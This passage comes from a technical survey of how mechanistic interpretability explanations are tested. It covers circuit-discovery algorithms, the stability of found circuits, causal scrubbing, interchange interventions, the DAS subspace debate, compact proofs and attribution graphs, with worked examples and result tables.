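Researchers can avoid relying on human-found circuits by building models whose circuits they know. They can do this with Tracr, the compiler that produced the X-Proportion model. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr circuits. It recovered both with zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, but did poorly when the replacements were activations from other prompts. Miller and colleagues later traced the poor result on X-Proportion to a reference circuit that did not match the type of ablation used.

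InterpBench, a collection of small transformers by Gupta and colleagues (2024), is closer to ordinary models than compiled transformers are because its networks learn their weights through training. The training makes a prescribed circuit do the task and stops other parts from affecting the output. This provides a clear reference circuit, but it also suppresses the backups and redundant routes that make circuits in ordinary models hard to identify. An algorithm could therefore do well on InterpBench and still choose arbitrarily between redundant routes in ordinary models.

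The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) also covers ordinary trained models, where it has to rely on faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB. In the paper's own experiments on a copying task, however, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Average benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to which algorithm will work on a new task.

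### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The clearest evidence that many explanations can pass comes from toy networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and others (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output, and enumerated every candidate explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's output without error. A single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

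In language models, it is harder to separate the existence of several passing circuits from noise in the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56. Changing the search method's settings affected the circuits even more. On the Greater-Than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

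This shows that the search is unstable, but not that many good circuits exist. The circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were poor. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish the two problems, saying that more data or better estimates might reduce the instability, but that no amount of data would help if several circuits really fit equally well.

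Bayat Makou and colleagues started from better circuits. In their task, a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the sequence again, and must copy the word that came next. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

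Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, so the circuits looked specialised. To test this, the researchers took the core edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. If those extra edges did something specific to their band, they should have helped much more in that band than in others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
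|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

They helped almost equally in every condition. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits describe the same mechanism, and that they differ because small differences in the data affect which of several interchangeable edges ACDC selects.

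A control experiment supports their interpretation. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. The extra edges for one rule did not help with the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

Their other main argument is weaker. In the larger models, swapping internal states between prompts from different bands produced the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so two mechanisms that reach the answer differently could also pass this test.

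### Circuits on other prompts

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating two mechanisms as one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search had merged two mechanisms, but the combined circuit's faithfulness scores did not show this.

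The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by using active or passive sentences or adding more people, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on the other variants' prompts, across three models.

| Outcome for a pair of variants | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
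| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

One circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 on the question about the eighth. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last row as the strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms. A one-way result is ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap.

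Some failures to transfer may also come from the search. The researchers accounted for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for the possibility that EAP-IG might have returned a different circuit on another sample of the same variant. Repeating the search within each variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did within each band, would distinguish the two explanations. Circuit overlap can't distinguish them because it is almost the same for pairs that transfer fully and pairs that transfer in only one direction.

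### When the search builds the circuit

A search algorithm can also assemble a circuit that the model never uses. Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, hoping these models would contain smaller and clearer circuits. They then pruned each model for a narrow task, keeping the nodes that together did the task best.

A later replication confirmed that these weight-sparse models tend to yield smaller circuits that look interpretable. But pruning also worked on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Pruning selects nodes for success at the task rather than agreement with the original model, so it can combine them into a procedure that the original model does not follow.

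Some parts also behaved differently in the pruned circuits than in the full model, so the circuits did not accurately describe what those parts do in the model. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation at the end of the sentence depended on the gender of the first name and lowered the score for "him", but in the full model its activation there did not depend on the first name. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to all words, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

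In the last experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a good score. Many of those 77 circuits then failed almost completely on prompts with two names of the same gender, where the full model was right 81% of the time. Because the circuits make opposite predictions on these new prompts, they must implement different mechanisms, which their scores on the original prompts did not reveal.

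### Controls and repeated searches

The simplest control compares a circuit with random ones of the same size. All 75 circuits in the copying study beat 100 random sets of edges, but this is weak evidence because random edges need not form a working route from input to output. A stricter control runs the search on a network that lacks the ability being studied. Conmy and colleagues tried this by resetting networks' trained weights. ACDC and two other methods all matched the trained network better than the reset one, but the other two also had some success on the reset network, especially with zero ablation. This suggests they are more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

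Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into models met the criteria, while circuits found in trained models met them to varying degrees. Méloux and colleagues point out that such tests apply to one fixed circuit, so they cannot show whether a new sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit.

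The same limit applies to confidence intervals, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes for all scores of this kind. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires 738 randomly chosen tests to get within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, so the paper also provides wider intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks results along the way and stops early. When these intervals were applied to IOI circuits, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

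Only repeated searches show how much the circuit varies. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the edges that most of them select. Méloux and colleagues suggest using 100 resampled datasets and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. The copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models overlap much less than that, even though circuits from separate runs performed almost identically on one another's prompts. For those circuits, low overlap is a reason to distrust the exact list of edges, but not to conclude that the model has several mechanisms.

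## Which tests check the explanation and not only the list of parts?

Repeated searches can show that a list of edges is stable, but not what each part computes. To test a claim about what a part computes, researchers have to state it precisely enough for an experiment to contradict it.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a general way to test an explanation. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph much simpler than the model's own, with nodes that stand for quantities a person can understand. The researcher then matches each node to a part of the model. If the hypothesis is right, any two inputs that give a node the same value should be interchangeable at the matching part of the model.

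The example model takes three numbers. The researcher claims that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. The researcher also claims that the third number and part C play no role.

Under this hypothesis, a part can take its activation from any input that agrees with the original input on the quantity the part supposedly computes. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D can too, because at least one check succeeds on each input. B cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. A part that supposedly plays no role, such as C, can take its activation from any input.

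Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can at once, working back from the output:

1. Take a reference input, (5, 6, 7), and pick a random input that agrees with it about D, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first check, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second check, such as (1, 2, 6). For C, pick any input.
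3. Continue back to the raw numbers. A keeps the 9 but gets its second and third numbers from yet another input.
4. Run the model on this mixture and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of error.

D now receives "yes" from A and "no" from B, although both checks succeeded on the reference input. The answer should still be "yes". The final score is the share of the loss recovered, which is 100% if the scrubbed model does as well as the original and 0% if it does as badly as a baseline in which researchers have destroyed the relevant information.

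The Redwood team applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier, they help it complete a new "Durs" with "ley". On the standard account, a first-layer head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses these records to find what followed "Durs" last time. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised it to let the induction heads match up to three recent tokens and use several other first-layer heads, and the revised hypothesis recovered 89%. The standard account had described a real mechanism but left out much of the information the heads use.

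A second test concerned a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The full hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. A commenter pointed out that the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, whereas always giving the same probability, based on the 26% of strings that were balanced, would give a loss of about 0.57. The percentage looked good because it was measured against a baseline loss of 4.30, which comes from shuffling the answers of a very confident model. The percentage therefore means little without the baseline. The commenter still thought the result meaningful, since recalibrating the scrubbed model's confidence would probably make it better than a constant guess.

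A member of the team that found the IOI circuit later tested it with causal scrubbing. With the MLP layers left unrestricted, as in the original study, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. A stricter version, which also limited the routes through MLP layers, kept 22%. Scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The researcher attributed the gap to harsher ablation and to a difference in what was tested, since scrubbing tests routes while the original test kept whole heads. The result made them less confident in the explanation, but they did not seriously doubt the paper's claims.

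Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, says few researchers adopted it because it is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad (he thinks they are bad), and its scores are hard to interpret. In a comment on similar results, a member of the Redwood Research team wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

Some of the strictness comes from the method's design. It permits a swap only if two inputs agree exactly, so it handles continuous quantities badly, and it can only use inputs that are in the dataset. Erik Jenner and his co-authors, who compared several such tests, note that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, because scrubbing treats every route through the graph as a separate copy.

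Passing doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true, either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a task where the right answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis being tested is that it returns the second. Scrubbing then keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which corrects some answers and makes equally many others wrong. The average error is unchanged, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Comparing the outputs on each input separately would expose the error, but even then scrubbing could not show which of two features a part detects if they always occur together in the data.

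### Predicting how the answer should change

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is right. Under a hypothesis that every part needs every detail of the input, no swaps are allowed, so the hypothesis always passes. Causal abstraction uses a stricter test, in which the researcher changes a quantity in the proposed algorithm, makes the matching change in the model, and checks that both give the same new answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

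In the three-number model, both checks fail on (1, 2, 7), so the answer is "no". If the researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), the algorithm's first check succeeds and its answer becomes "yes", so the model's answer should change too. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. Causal scrubbing excludes this swap because the first check gives different results on the two inputs.

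Neither test is always stricter than the other. Scrubbing treats each route separately, so it can mix more inputs in a single run and may catch errors that interchange interventions miss. Interchange interventions compare only the final answers, so they can accept an explanation with invented intermediate steps, as long as those steps don't affect the output. Jenner and his co-authors conclude that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

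Researchers also need to know which part of the model to match with each quantity. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers can miss a structure that is there if they test the wrong matches. Networks often store information in a direction, a weighted combination of many activations, rather than in one neuron or head. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to find a direction for which interchange interventions have the predicted effect.

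### When the search creates what it finds

DAS can succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally use, the problem mentioned earlier in connection with Makelov's work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

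Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second has a connection but is always 0. If we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for input 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

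Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI sentence, then measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model favors the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Direction in an MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
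|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole layer or stream at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means disconnected from the Name Mover Heads, which use the position cue to choose a name. The residual-stream direction passes all three checks and closely matches the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. The MLP direction fails because removing a component that cannot affect the output eliminates most of the direction's effect.

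Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and show that a sound direction can fail the second check. In the toy network, the third unit on its own is the obviously correct answer, but the direction it defines also has a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. In their own work they routinely see much higher figures, such as about 85%.

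The toy calculation is correct, so losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed does not prove an illusion. But Makelov and colleagues also found that patching the whole MLP layer did not move the answer as intended, and that they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Because the search also succeeds on random weights, its success is poor evidence that the direction reflects something the model learned. They respond to the low success rate by arguing that several parts share the job in this circuit, so a single part can matter without changing the top answer.

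DAS considers only linear combinations of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map between activations and the algorithm's quantities. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one being that different inputs produce different activations. In experiments, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, so the map was supplying the algorithm that the test was supposed to find in the model.

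Linear maps avoid this result, but there is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear search can miss it. High accuracy therefore supports a hypothesis only together with an assumption about how the model stores information. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, so measuring the map's complexity provides information that accuracy alone does not. They know of no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

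### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by what it helps to prove. Running a small model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this is slow. A model that finds the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 17 million possible inputs. An explanation should allow a faster proof. For example, if an attention head always attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can bound the errors in attending and in copying separately, without checking every combination.

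A good explanation should therefore give a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for the worst effect the missing part could have, and the guaranteed accuracy falls. Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that the models deviated from the explanations in many small ways with no pattern, and a proof has to allow for these deviations adding up, though each may be harmless.

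Networks trained on group arithmetic show why this test is useful. In one such task, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices, and scores every candidate answer c by

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

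which is largest when c is the right answer. Stander and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks and reported a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the first object to third place", and the network combines these classes to identify the answer. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on the network's internals, so those experiments had not settled which algorithm was right.

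Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found further structure in the weights that connects the two explanations, and turned the combined explanation into a proof. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is strong evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, although a weak bound can also result from a poorly constructed proof. Nobody has shown that such proofs are practical for a large language model, which has far more unexplained deviations.

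### Circuits made of learned features

All these tests need units whose roles can be described, but a whole attention head may have several roles. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) instead built circuits from features, which they obtained with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. They added error nodes to hold whatever the features fail to reproduce, and estimated each node's effect on the output with gradients, much as attribution patching does. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of a small Pythia model's behaviour, while a circuit of single neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half.

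Anthropic's attribution graphs extend this approach to a production model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the model's MLP layers using sparse features, and substitute it for those layers to build a replacement model. For a single prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference from the original model and fix the attention patterns at their original values. One feature's influence on another is then the product of an activation and a weight, and they draw the strongest influences as a graph.

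This version of the replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. Without error nodes, the best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. This version also fixes the attention patterns, so the graph cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

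To test the explanation itself, researchers perturb features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas leading to "Austin". Replacing them with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers predicted this result before the intervention, and it supports the proposed intermediate step. It does not show that the graph includes every important route. A successful intervention can also work through an unusual route, as the dispute over subspaces illustrates. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

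A later toy study from Anthropic identified a more basic risk, which is that a transcoder can match a network's outputs while using a different mechanism. The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values, using data in which one input appeared repeatedly. The transcoder learned a feature that memorised the answer for that input, although the network computed it like any other. A graph built on this transcoder would misrepresent the network's mechanism even if the error nodes were small.

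### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers think these difficulties justify changing the standard. Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that researchers should show that interpretability tools are useful for tasks engineers care about, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly moved away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where progress can be measured. Shlegeris drew the same conclusion from causal scrubbing. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models, and recommends measuring performance on practical tasks instead.

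The strongest argument for this view is that usefulness is hard to fake. The result of a practical task doesn't depend on the choice of ablation, and researchers can compare a tool with simpler methods that involve no explanation. Marks and colleagues passed a test of this kind with a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but relied on gender. They made it much less dependent on gender by removing the features that people judged irrelevant.

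A tool can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. ROME edits facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its developers chose the layer by tracing where the model seemed to store the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023) then found that editing also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because such an edit is nearly equivalent to patching a direction, so it can also work by activating a dormant route. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that ROME can change what the model says about the Eiffel Tower, but weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.
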